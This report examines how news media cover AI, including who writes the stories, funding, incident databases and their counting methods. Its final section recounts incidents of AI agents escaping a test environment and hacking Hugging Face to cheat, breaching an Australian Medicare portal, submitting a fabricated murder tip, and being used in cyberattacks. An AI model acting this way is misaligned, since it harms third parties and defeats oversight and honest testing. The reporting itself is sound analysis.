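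Even so, specialists can have written only a minority of AI stories. Allaham and colleagues found 178,172 links to recognised news outlets that matched their AI search terms over 34 months, or about 5,200 a month. If each of Hashim's 120 journalists had written two stories a week, together they would have produced about 1,040 a month, a fifth of that number. The specialists' true share could be higher, because many of the links may repeat agency copy or mention a chatbot only in passing. But business, politics and general reporters who cover AI occasionally must still write a large part of the coverage.

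In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (Filan, 2025), Hashim said AI reporters had told him they wanted to cover far more than they had time for. He mainly blamed the news industry's finances, and added that building an AI desk takes time while the subject changes quickly. Porto, describing the pressure from the editor's side, said a story that is even a day late can lose its value.

Hashim also thought that most journalists did not believe AI could soon do nearly everything a person can. Magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who expected it, but treated the belief as a curiosity. He found the scepticism justified, given how often technologists have promised to change the world, but wanted reporters to consider what would follow if the claims were true. The scepticism affects which stories reporters choose as well as the tone of their coverage. A reporter who regards loss of control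 as science fiction will see an agent that evades an instruction as a software bug, and software bugs seldom make the news. Hashim was speaking before the agent incidents of 2026, and attitudes may have changed since.

### Relying on the people who build it

The most detailed newsroom research on AI comes from Canada. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) interviewed French- and English-speaking journalists and used software to sort articles from five major newspapers by topic. They wanted to know why disputes that were lively among researchers and policymakers seemed so mild in the press. *Freezing out* gives its name to the process they describe, in which the ordinary routines of journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and governments cool a controversy without anyone having to suppress it.

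Journalists have a sensible reason to ask people who build AI to explain it. One journalist asked researchers studying AI coverage who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". In Canada, these experts often ran companies or sat on publicly funded bodies that promoted AI, so they were also advocates for the technology. The researchers' summary, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, covers newspaper articles from 2012 to 2021. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the Mila AI institute, is named nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, is mentioned 71 times.

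News coverage never completely shut out controversy over AI. Blottiere (2023), whose thesis draws on 14 interviews from the same project, found that coverage eventually turned to AI's failures because concrete results were lacking. In 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI development. Reporters kept calling the same small group of scientists, but some of them now had alarming things to say. Dandurand and his co-authors argue that this didn't reopen the controversy, because coverage of the letter drew attention away from existing harms such as racism and worker exploitation, and promoted "responsible AI", which they consider mostly toothless.

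*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists four misleading comparisons between AI and people, six kinds of exaggerated or untestable claim, two ways of trusting self-interested sources, and six ways of hiding a product's limits. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, drew the list from more than 50 articles in the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. The most frequent pitfalls included robot pictures, hyperbole and the reuse of companies' publicity terms, according to CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*.

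In their accompanying post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems in a 1,500-word New York Times feature from 2019 about Bakpax, a program for marking schoolwork. The feature's sources were nearly all company spokespeople, and it played down the work that teachers did to keep the system running. Bakpax closed in 2022. The AI researcher Abeba Birhane similarly said in an article by Princeton CITP that reporters who repeat what a model's producer tells them "just end up becoming a PR machine themselves".

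The checklist describes bad articles but doesn't estimate how common they are. It also predates ChatGPT, and parts of it are out of date. The first pitfall it lists is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they soon may. Avoiding this was good advice for articles about marking software in 2022, but a reporter who followed it today would misdescribe AI agents. The advice on sources has lasted better, and it fits Vicsek and colleagues' finding that articles quoting only people with a stake in a product were the most favourable.

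### Who pays for AI journalism

AI companies have become a source of income for the news outlets that cover them. By January 2025, when it agreed to fund four local newsrooms for Axios, OpenAI had arrangements with 19 publishers and news organisations, including the Associated Press, Le Monde and The Atlantic (Nieman Lab, 2025). Many are licensing deals, in which a publisher lets the company use its articles in return for money or technology. In July 2026, OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, a local news charity, another $5 million and $3 million in technology credits over two years, according to *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) by Axios, which also receives OpenAI funding. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for two American journalism schools. Facebook and Google had earlier committed over $250 million each to journalism,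 though Facebook's owner later ended most of its funding, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

People worried about AI also fund reporting. Tarbell places fellows in newsrooms for nine months, with 2026 stipends of $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and up to $110,000 for senior ones (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*). Hosts have included Bloomberg, the Guardian and Time. In June 2026, Tarbell also offered reporting grants of $1,000 to $20,000 in six areas, including AI's effects on jobs and the accountability of leading AI companies (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*).

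The fellowships caused a dispute in late 2025, which Tani (2025) describes in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately that one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people familiar with the arrangements at several host outlets confirmed that the outlets' own editors were in charge. Tani still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters whose pay comes from a group with a position on the subject. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

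A newsroom short of money had an AI reporter because someone else was paying, and the reporter produced a story that OpenAI disliked. This is perhaps the best evidence that funding affects which stories appear, but it does not show that the story was slanted. Tarbell's director said OpenAI had not addressed the story's factual findings, and OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

The evidence that AI companies' money influences the choice of stories is weaker. Semafor reported that licensing deals made it difficult for many members of a publishers' trade group to sue OpenAI for using their articles, which constrains the publishers' lawyers rather than their reporters. A writer for Spitfire News, who talked her way into a ChatGPT briefing for New York journalists, got the impression that many reporters were unconvinced by the product while people with more editorial power had accepted OpenAI's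 case. If she is right, the influence would show up in which stories editors assign, but this is one person's impression of one event. A proper test would compare an outlet's stories about OpenAI before and after a deal, using its stories about AI companies that don't pay it as a baseline.

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology news and talk show. The show reaches about 70,000 viewers an episode, according to The Nation (2026), and reportedly cost in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. It reports to OpenAI's head of communications but is supposed to keep control of its guests and content, which The Decoder calls contradictory.

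### Is danger good marketing?

Many critics of the industry think that companies benefit when the news describes their products as dangerous. 404 Media reports this view in an article about David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for its own benefit. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI companies publicly warn about their own technology, and reporters repeat the warnings.
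2. Audiences hear a claim that a product is dangerous as a claim that it is powerful.
3. Seeming powerful brings a company investment, customers or influence over regulation.
4. Those gains are larger than the costs of the same coverage.

If all four hold, companies profit from coverage of the danger. Some critics conclude from this that profit is the motive for the warnings, or that the danger is invented, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

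In its account of the early Time article, VentureBeat described the new Claude as "smart enough to potentially help novices create new bioweapons". This presented Anthropic's safety concern as a measure of the model's intelligence, and the next paragraph discussed the lack of details about size and cost.

The third is plausible for investors, who may well pay more for a technology that sounds world-changing. It is less convincing for regulation. One version of the argument is that large companies talk up danger to get rules that small rivals can't afford. But according to 404 Media's summary of Anthropic's defence, the company supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, only once it exempted all but the biggest developers. Such a law burdens Anthropic but not its smaller competitors.

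The fourth premise has looked weaker since the summer of 2026. In early June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. The Miami Herald links the order to official unease about Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The administration then forced Anthropic to take Mythos and a companion model offline on national security grounds, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. It also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor. Officials may have been reacting to the models' capabilities rather than to their makers' statements. A national security ban also gives a model some publicity, but the company can't sell the model while it is offline.

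OpenAI's conduct is also evidence against the idea that AI companies gain from frightening coverage. If OpenAI did, it would have had less reason to buy a talk show. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) connects that purchase to the industry's poor reputation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he denies that warnings are the main cause and blames an older distrust of companies and governments, though he has given such warnings himself and so has a reason not to blame them.

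Critics could reply that companies welcome stories about what AI might do one day but dislike stories about what it has already done. This version of the marketing argument is more persuasive, because a model that might help build a weapon sounds powerful, while a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice sounds defective. The maker's earlier warnings could also help the patient's lawyer show that the company knew of the risk. So the marketing argument, if it holds at all, applies to hypothetical dangers and not to the less visible failures that reporters already struggle to cover.

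Motives are harder to establish. Hashim thinks that people in the industry who predict very powerful AI sincerely believe it is coming. Anthropic's dispute over open models, which anyone can download and run, could reflect sincere concern or commercial interest. In July 2026, OpenAI, Google and dozens of others signed a letter on the subject, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes how this left the company isolated. Amodei wants tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, but free rivals also threaten the closed models that Anthropic sells.

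The argument that warnings about AI are marketing is weakest when the people giving them sell no AI. Hawking died in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop work for six months. Campaign groups raise money from people who share their fears, so they have some stake in the warnings, but they don't gain when an AI model seems powerful enough to buy.

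## Model releases and safety incidents in counts of news stories

Companies make launches easy to cover, while failures take weeks of reporting, so one would expect model releases to get more coverage than incidents. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts total stories or stories per event. Suppose that in one year newspapers publish 12,000 stories about 40 model releases and 6,000 stories about 1,000 incidents. Releases get twice as much coverage in total, but the average release gets 300 stories and the average incident gets six. The totals matter more for what readers come to believe about AI. Judging whether editors neglect incidents requires the figure per event, and therefore a count of the incidents themselves.

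Researchers mostly take their counts from two public databases, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database. Both were designed to track harm from AI rather than to study journalism.

### How the OECD monitor works

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, set out its terms in May 2024 in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

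- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not done so.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor has applied these definitions to the news since November 2024:

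1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
2. The monitor retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, such as "generative AI", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
3. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
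4. The same two models label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. If an event starts out as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard. If none of its articles describes either, it drops out.
5. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and records details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from leading outlets.
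6. Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning to the new one. The model then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them or needs its own entry.

The OECD monitor runs daily on events from one to four days earlier. The OECD warns that articles published after those four days are likely to appear as a separate event, so a failure could be counted twice if a lawsuit brings it back into the news months later. The monitor used older machine-learning methods before November 2024. The OECD has been relabelling the earlier entries, but until it finishes, part of any long-run trend may come from the change of method.

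The methodology page gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor records each day: about 10, out of roughly 1,000 AI events, and 30. The running total rose from about 16,133 at the end of June 2026 to about 19,438 on 27 November, an average between those figures of about 22 a day. If there were still 1,000 AI events a day, incidents and hazards would make up about 2% of them.

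That is far below the roughly 40% of articles in which Allaham and colleagues found a harm. They counted any article that described a negative effect of AI, while the OECD judges whether the event itself is an incident or a hazard. A story about a bank's new chatbot that includes a paragraph on customers who lost money because of its mistakes would probably count in their study, but might well not count under the OECD's method.

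### Rising numbers and a falling share

According to the web page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". Both can be true if incidents grow more slowly than AI news as a whole. Suppose the number of incidents in the news rises from 200 one year to 500 a few years later, while the number of all AI events rises from 10,000 to 40,000. Incidents have multiplied by 2.5 and all AI events by four, so the share of incidents falls from 2% to 1.25%.

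The effect on a reader depends on how much AI news they read. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen AI stories each year would expect to see two incidents in the first year and about one in the second. They would have to read 160 stories in the second year to expect two again, and if they read 400 because there is more AI coverage, the expected number rises to five. So the public may hear about more AI failures than before even as the share of AI stories about them falls.

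The share may no longer be falling. At the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) presented an analysis of the same monitor and found that the number of incidents was rising while their rate relative to all AI events "remains stable". The web page's sentence about a falling share had the same wording in June, November and December 2026, so it may describe older data. In both accounts the number of incidents has risen, and neither suggests that incidents have grown faster than AI news as a whole.

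The OECD's percentage is also a share of events, not of articles. An incident that appears in three local papers counts once, and so does one that stays on front pages for two weeks, though the second may count twice if it outlasts the four-day window. The percentage could therefore fall while the biggest incidents were getting more coverage than before.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. Some shares grew, some shrank, and others rose and fell.

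These proportions are easy to misread because they must add up to 100%, so a theme's share can fall even as the number of reports about it grows. If reports about privacy went from 60 out of 200 to 100 out of 500, their number would rise by two-thirds, but their share would drop from 30% to 20% and privacy would count as a declining theme. The OECD describes some themes as getting "comparatively less coverage", a careful phrase that doesn't imply that they got less coverage in absolute terms or that the danger has receded.

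### What the monitor counts as a hazard

Not all of the nearly 20,000 AI incidents and hazards on the list are accidents or near misses. Of 50 entries near the top on three dates in June, November and December 2026, 21 were incidents and 29 were hazards.

At least nine of those 29 hazards were warnings or forecasts, including a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service (MI6), remarks by the pope on military AI, and a JP Morgan report on future job losses. A speech about a danger hardly meets the OECD's definition, which requires an event in which an AI system could plausibly have caused harm. Counting speeches makes the hazard total partly a measure of how much prominent people talk about AI risk, so it would rise in a month with many warnings even if no AI system had done anything new.

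Some entries are plain mistakes. In June the monitor listed a safety system in German swimming pools as a hazard. The system uses more than 20 cameras to spot swimmers in trouble and alert lifeguards. The model's explanation was that it "could plausibly lead to preventing harm" or, if it failed, to harm. But preventing harm is the opposite of what defines a hazard, and counting possible failure would make nearly any safety equipment a hazard. An app built by Mexican students to predict forest fires and a South Korean city's disaster-mapping platform were also listed as hazards, for similar reasons.

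The monitor's entries about products are harder to use in a comparison with releases because they are company announcements. In December, the hazards included Tesla's plan for its cars to drive themselves worldwide by 2027, and an entry that combined Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot with two Chinese robotics stories. A researcher who treated the monitor's entries as safety news and everything else as ordinary AI news would misclassify some product launches.

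The grouping step also misses some duplicates. Two entries dated 4 December describe the same fall in bitcoin's price, and both attribute it to fears that AI could help break bitcoin's cryptography.

Fifty entries from three dates are a small and unsystematic sample, so the error rate over the whole list could be higher or lower. But the OECD seems to have become more cautious about what the list represents. In June its page called the tool a monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources", and by late November the page called it a "media discourse monitor".

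### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database relies on people more than the OECD does. It is a crowdsourced collection of news reports grouped under numbered incidents, so one incident can have many reports. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or about 4.4 reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Counting reports per incident could give some indication of how much attention each incident got, which the OECD's percentage doesn't, but the database includes only the reports that people submitted, not everything published.

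Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, three business students at George Washington University, used the collection to study how journalism about AI incidents had changed. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), they converted each report into numbers that represent its wording, so that software could place similar reports close together on a map and find clusters, and then compared the maps for different years.

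Reporting on AI incidents seems to have picked up around 2015, with stories about robots, self-driving cars, and racism and sexism in search results. Stories about robot accidents became less common after 2018. By 2019 attention had moved to systems that affect many people at once, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 ChatGPT and other generative AI brought a surge in stories. Self-driving cars formed a separate cluster throughout. Chen and colleagues describe a shift from physical incidents with a narrow target to digital ones with broad effects.

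Their maps also show a dip in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, which they attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than to fewer incidents. Someone charting the database without knowing this might conclude that AI became safer that year or that reporters lost interest.

The shift towards digital harms has continued in newer figures. TIME reported in January 2026 that incidents of people misusing AI, mainly for scams and disinformation, had grown the most, increasing eightfold since 2022. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved. Since then, deepfake video has accounted for more incidents than those three combined.

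*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new incidents in the collection between May and July 2026, up 36% from 109 in the previous three months. Given the 2022 dip, readers would need to check how the editors spent their time before treating such a change as a trend in AI failures, or even in news about them.

The number of recorded incidents also depends heavily on who collects them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools three databases built from news reports, taking 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC, and 7,027 from the OECD. The OECD's total is almost six times that of the AI Incident Database. I suspect this is largely because the OECD's software accepts items that a human editor would reject, though it also covers more of the world's press.

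Most of the incidents in these collections are also not about the safety of new models. In September 2026, the home page of the AI Incident Database featured a Californian police officer who had used licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing. This case belongs in a database of harms involving AI, but we can learn little from it about how the press treats incidents such as an AI agent breaking out of a test.

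### What the databases miss

None of these collections can include an incident that no outlet reported. If no reporter finds out about the invented hospital failure, the collections will leave it out entirely instead of listing it as ignored by the news. The OECD acknowledges this in *AI Incidents*, where it explains that it starts with incidents in the media because many incidents are never disclosed publicly.

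Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes at least three things: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. In simplified form,

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × chance of a report.

If use doubles, harm per use halves and the chance that a harm is reported doubles, the database records twice as many incidents even though total harm has not changed. Some harms are also more likely to be reported than others. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases drawn from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms, which is what one would expect from Galtung and Ruge's argument about pace.

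One case study concerns chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two from 2024 each described one person, while those from 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations in total. Six of the 12 were individual cases and three were safety tests, so nearly all of those conversations must come from the other three entries, one of which was based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, but in this count one death has the same weight as a disclosure that may cover tens of thousands of conversations.

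In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had behaved unexpectedly, according to Parekh's *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor had fewer than 20,000 entries for all years and all types of AI. Most of the episodes may have been harmless, so not all of them would belong in an incident database. But even a reader who had followed every published case would have had a poor idea of how many episodes there were.

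A full official register of incidents would solve much of this, but none exists. Mengesha and colleagues describe the rules as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it doesn't require anyone to combine or publish those reports. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only the most serious events at a few leading developers, and neither requires public disclosure.

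The missing cases would make press coverage of releases and incidents look more even than it was. If 900 of the 1,000 incidents that shared 6,000 stories in the earlier example had received no coverage, a database drawn from news would contain only the other 100, which would average 60 stories each. At 300 stories per release, a release would appear to get five times as many stories as an incident, when the true ratio is 50 to one.

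### Comparing releases with incidents

No published study appears to have counted coverage of model releases and of safety incidents by the same method. The closest measure is the OECD monitor's falling share of AI news about incidents and hazards, but it is only a rough substitute. The rest of the monitor's total includes stories about share prices, school policies, court rulings, new laws and films as well as new models. The share of stories about incidents could therefore fall while the share about releases fell faster.

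Research on model releases has the opposite gap. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* found that positive coverage in 2025 spiked around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements, then fell away, but it did not compare these spikes with those that follow incidents. The Decoder reported that the Bing chatbot announcement in early 2023 drew more coverage than any earlier chatbot news, though a US congressional hearing also caused a spike later that spring. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* tracked 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages over the two years after ChatGPT's launch and found an early burst of novelty coverage followed by steady attention. These findings fit the idea that releases draw heavy coverage, but a serious incident might draw just as much.

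A proper comparison would need lists of events compiled independently of news coverage. Releases are easy to list because companies announce and date them. For incidents, a researcher could combine company disclosures, court filings, regulators' decisions and security advisories, and keep every case that met a fixed definition, whether or not any outlet had reported it. Undisclosed failures would still be missing, so the comparison would cover only incidents the press could have known about.

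The researcher would then search the same outlets for stories about each event over the same length of time, perhaps 30 days. For incidents, the search period should start on the day the information became public. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* notes that reports can trail events by days or months, so a search that began with the event might end before any reporter could have heard of it. The researcher could use existing tools such as the Media Cloud database for online news and the Internet Archive's collection for television, both of which the Columbia Journalism Review used in its study of early ChatGPT coverage. Incidents with no stories would have to count as zeros. The median would be more informative than the average, since one heavily covered event can raise the average even when hundreds of others were ignored.

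Fame is the biggest confounder when comparing counts of launch and incident stories. In CARMA's figures for 2025, ChatGPT featured in 36% of AI coverage and Claude in 4%, so a comparison of OpenAI's launches with other companies' failures would mostly reflect differences in fame. It would be fairer to compare launches and incidents at the same company in the same year, and to separate minor updates from major models and trivial faults from serious harm. Stories that fit both categories, such as a launch report that leads with the model's dangers, need a category of their own because the result would otherwise depend on how coders classified them.

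Even a large gap between coverage of releases and incidents would not show that editors had chosen badly. A model that a billion people will use may deserve more stories than a fault that affected forty, and counting stories cannot establish the right ratio. But the data could help explain the gap. If incidents that companies disclosed got nearly as much coverage as launches, and incidents that outsiders uncovered got almost none, the cause would be reporters' access to information more than a preference for good news. If both kinds of incident got little coverage, editors' judgments of what is newsworthy would be the more likely explanation.

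## Why some AI incidents and attacks became major news

Between November 2025 and October 2026, four incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI got national or international coverage. They differed in how much harm they did, who the victims were and how long the public waited to hear about them. A count of incidents can't explain why some failures stay in the news for weeks while others never get beyond a technical report, but individual cases can rule out some explanations.

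### How four incidents became public

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The hackers stole data from several of these organisations, according to the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) says AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's 13-page report did not name the targets, of which there were about 30. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September, according to the AI Incident Database.

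Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agent was its own, according to ORX News' *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing*. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in a supposedly sealed environment. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test, though they stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later found that the attack was much larger than earlier accounts had suggested. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that about 700 agents, instead of one or two, took part over six days.

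The third case began on 19 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Government staff then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed it himself on 24 September,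 Australian time (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

In the fourth case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and on 18 July the model used the form on that page to submit a made-up eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October and the public two days later. The police then found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

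| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign | Detected mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic | About two months from detection |
| Hugging Face hack | From about 11 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 5 days; about 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal breach | 19 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
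| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic | 83 days |

In all four cases, the first public account came from a company or a government, not a reporter's investigation. Hugging Face is the only victim known to have detected the intrusion itself. The Australian agency and the Philadelphia police learned of their cases from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had found them by searching their own records. Without those searches, probably nobody outside the companies would know about either case.

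### Why the coverage is hard to compare

No one appears to have published a count of news stories about these four cases that uses the same outlets and the same number of days after disclosure. The two main incident databases list articles for some of the cases, but those lists aren't enough to determine which case got the most attention.

The OECD monitor's entry on the spying campaign lists many articles. The first 31 date from 13 and 14 November 2025 and come from outlets including the BBC, El País, National Review and India's Economic Times. Three of them instead cover Anthropic's method for measuring political bias in Claude, which the company published on the same day it announced the campaign. A fourth is that announcement, and a fifth is Yahoo's copy of the BBC story. At most 26 of the 31 are distinct news stories about the attack, so the raw count is nearly a fifth too high.

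The monitor has the opposite problem with the Hugging Face hack, which has at least seven separate entries. The first is from 21 July and the latest, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), is from 23 August. Counting the entries would make one hack look like seven, and counting only the articles under the first entry would miss a month of coverage. Some entries also get basic facts wrong. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the hack to 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced it.

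The AI Incident Database groups reports more reliably, though it holds only reports that people submit. It has 34 reports on the spying campaign, including one from Japan, ITmedia's *Anthropic reports that "Claude" was exploited by Chinese government-affiliated attackers* (2025). It had 12 on the Hugging Face hack by about mid-August. It has 16 on a case in which Claude Opus 4.7, during a security test, broke into a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target, and four on an incident during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. These totals come from different dates, so the gap between 12 and 16 doesn't mean that the press paid more attention to the Claude Opus 4.7 case than to the Hugging Face hack.

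The cases therefore can't be ranked by how much coverage they received. But if even one became national news without a particular feature, a story doesn't need that feature to get national coverage.

### Harm and named victims

AI incidents can apparently become major news without causing serious harm. The false tip never reached a detective, yet Sinkewicz's *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (2026) was on Fox Business's website the same evening. Three days later, the local radio station 102.5 The Bone had the story on its site as *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The Medicare agent reached non-public files, but Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

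Reporters may have covered these incidents partly because of the harm that future ones could cause. Fortune (2026) quotes Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, who expected events like the Hugging Face hack to become much more common. Concern about future incidents would help explain why an AI agent's unsuccessful lie to the police received more than brief local coverage.

An incident can become major news without a named victim. The spying campaign had about 30 unnamed victims and still reached newspapers on several continents within two days. But names seem to help. Anthropic's report of 9 October described a second case, in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step. Anthropic didn't name the website. The Associated Press gave that case one sentence and focused the rest of its story on Philadelphia.

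The comparison is useful because the company, the date and the type of misbehaviour were the same, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a name. The Philadelphia case also had a murder, an invented witness and a police department that could speak about "real victims, grieving families", while a story about an unnamed agency has nobody to give a quotation like that.

Named victims can also supply evidence. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), by late July Hugging Face had published a detailed report on the hack, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. Reporters could therefore check OpenAI's account against Hugging Face's.

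### The name of the attacker

OpenAI's admission, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, offers a rough test of whether the attacker's identity matters, because it linked the same intrusion to a famous company. Hugging Face had said on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, which should have been enough for a database of AI incidents to list the attack. But the earliest of the OECD monitor's seven entries is from 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, and the AI Incident Database created its entry on 22 July.

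OpenAI's statement also turned the story from an unexplained break-in into an escape from a laboratory, with a motive familiar to anyone who has taken an exam. The timing fits either OpenAI's fame or the escape as the explanation, and both probably mattered.

The companies' wording may have mattered too. OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident", and news outlets said the models had gone rogue, as in Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the companies seemed to blame the model. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* later advised journalists on how to avoid making machines sound more human than they are.

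Anthropic had a similar incident that month. Its Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and the company attributed this to a misconfiguration, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). A misconfiguration sounds more routine than a rogue AI. Anthropic may have been describing a different technical cause, so its wording isn't evidence of spin. But reporters who relied on each company's description would have written very different stories about similar incidents.

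### Readers, governments and delay

Relevance to readers helps explain the Medicare coverage better than it explains coverage of the other incidents. Medicare is more familiar to Australians than Hugging Face is to most newspaper readers. The breached system held statistics, though, and some headlines made this clearer than others. SBS News wrote that an agent had "hacked Medicare", which could easily make people fear for their own records. The trade press was more specific, as in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

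The Australian government was also unusually involved. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Reporters could therefore cover an open conflict between a head of government and a famous company. The same facts would probably have got less attention if a spokesperson for the agency that runs Medicare had announced them.

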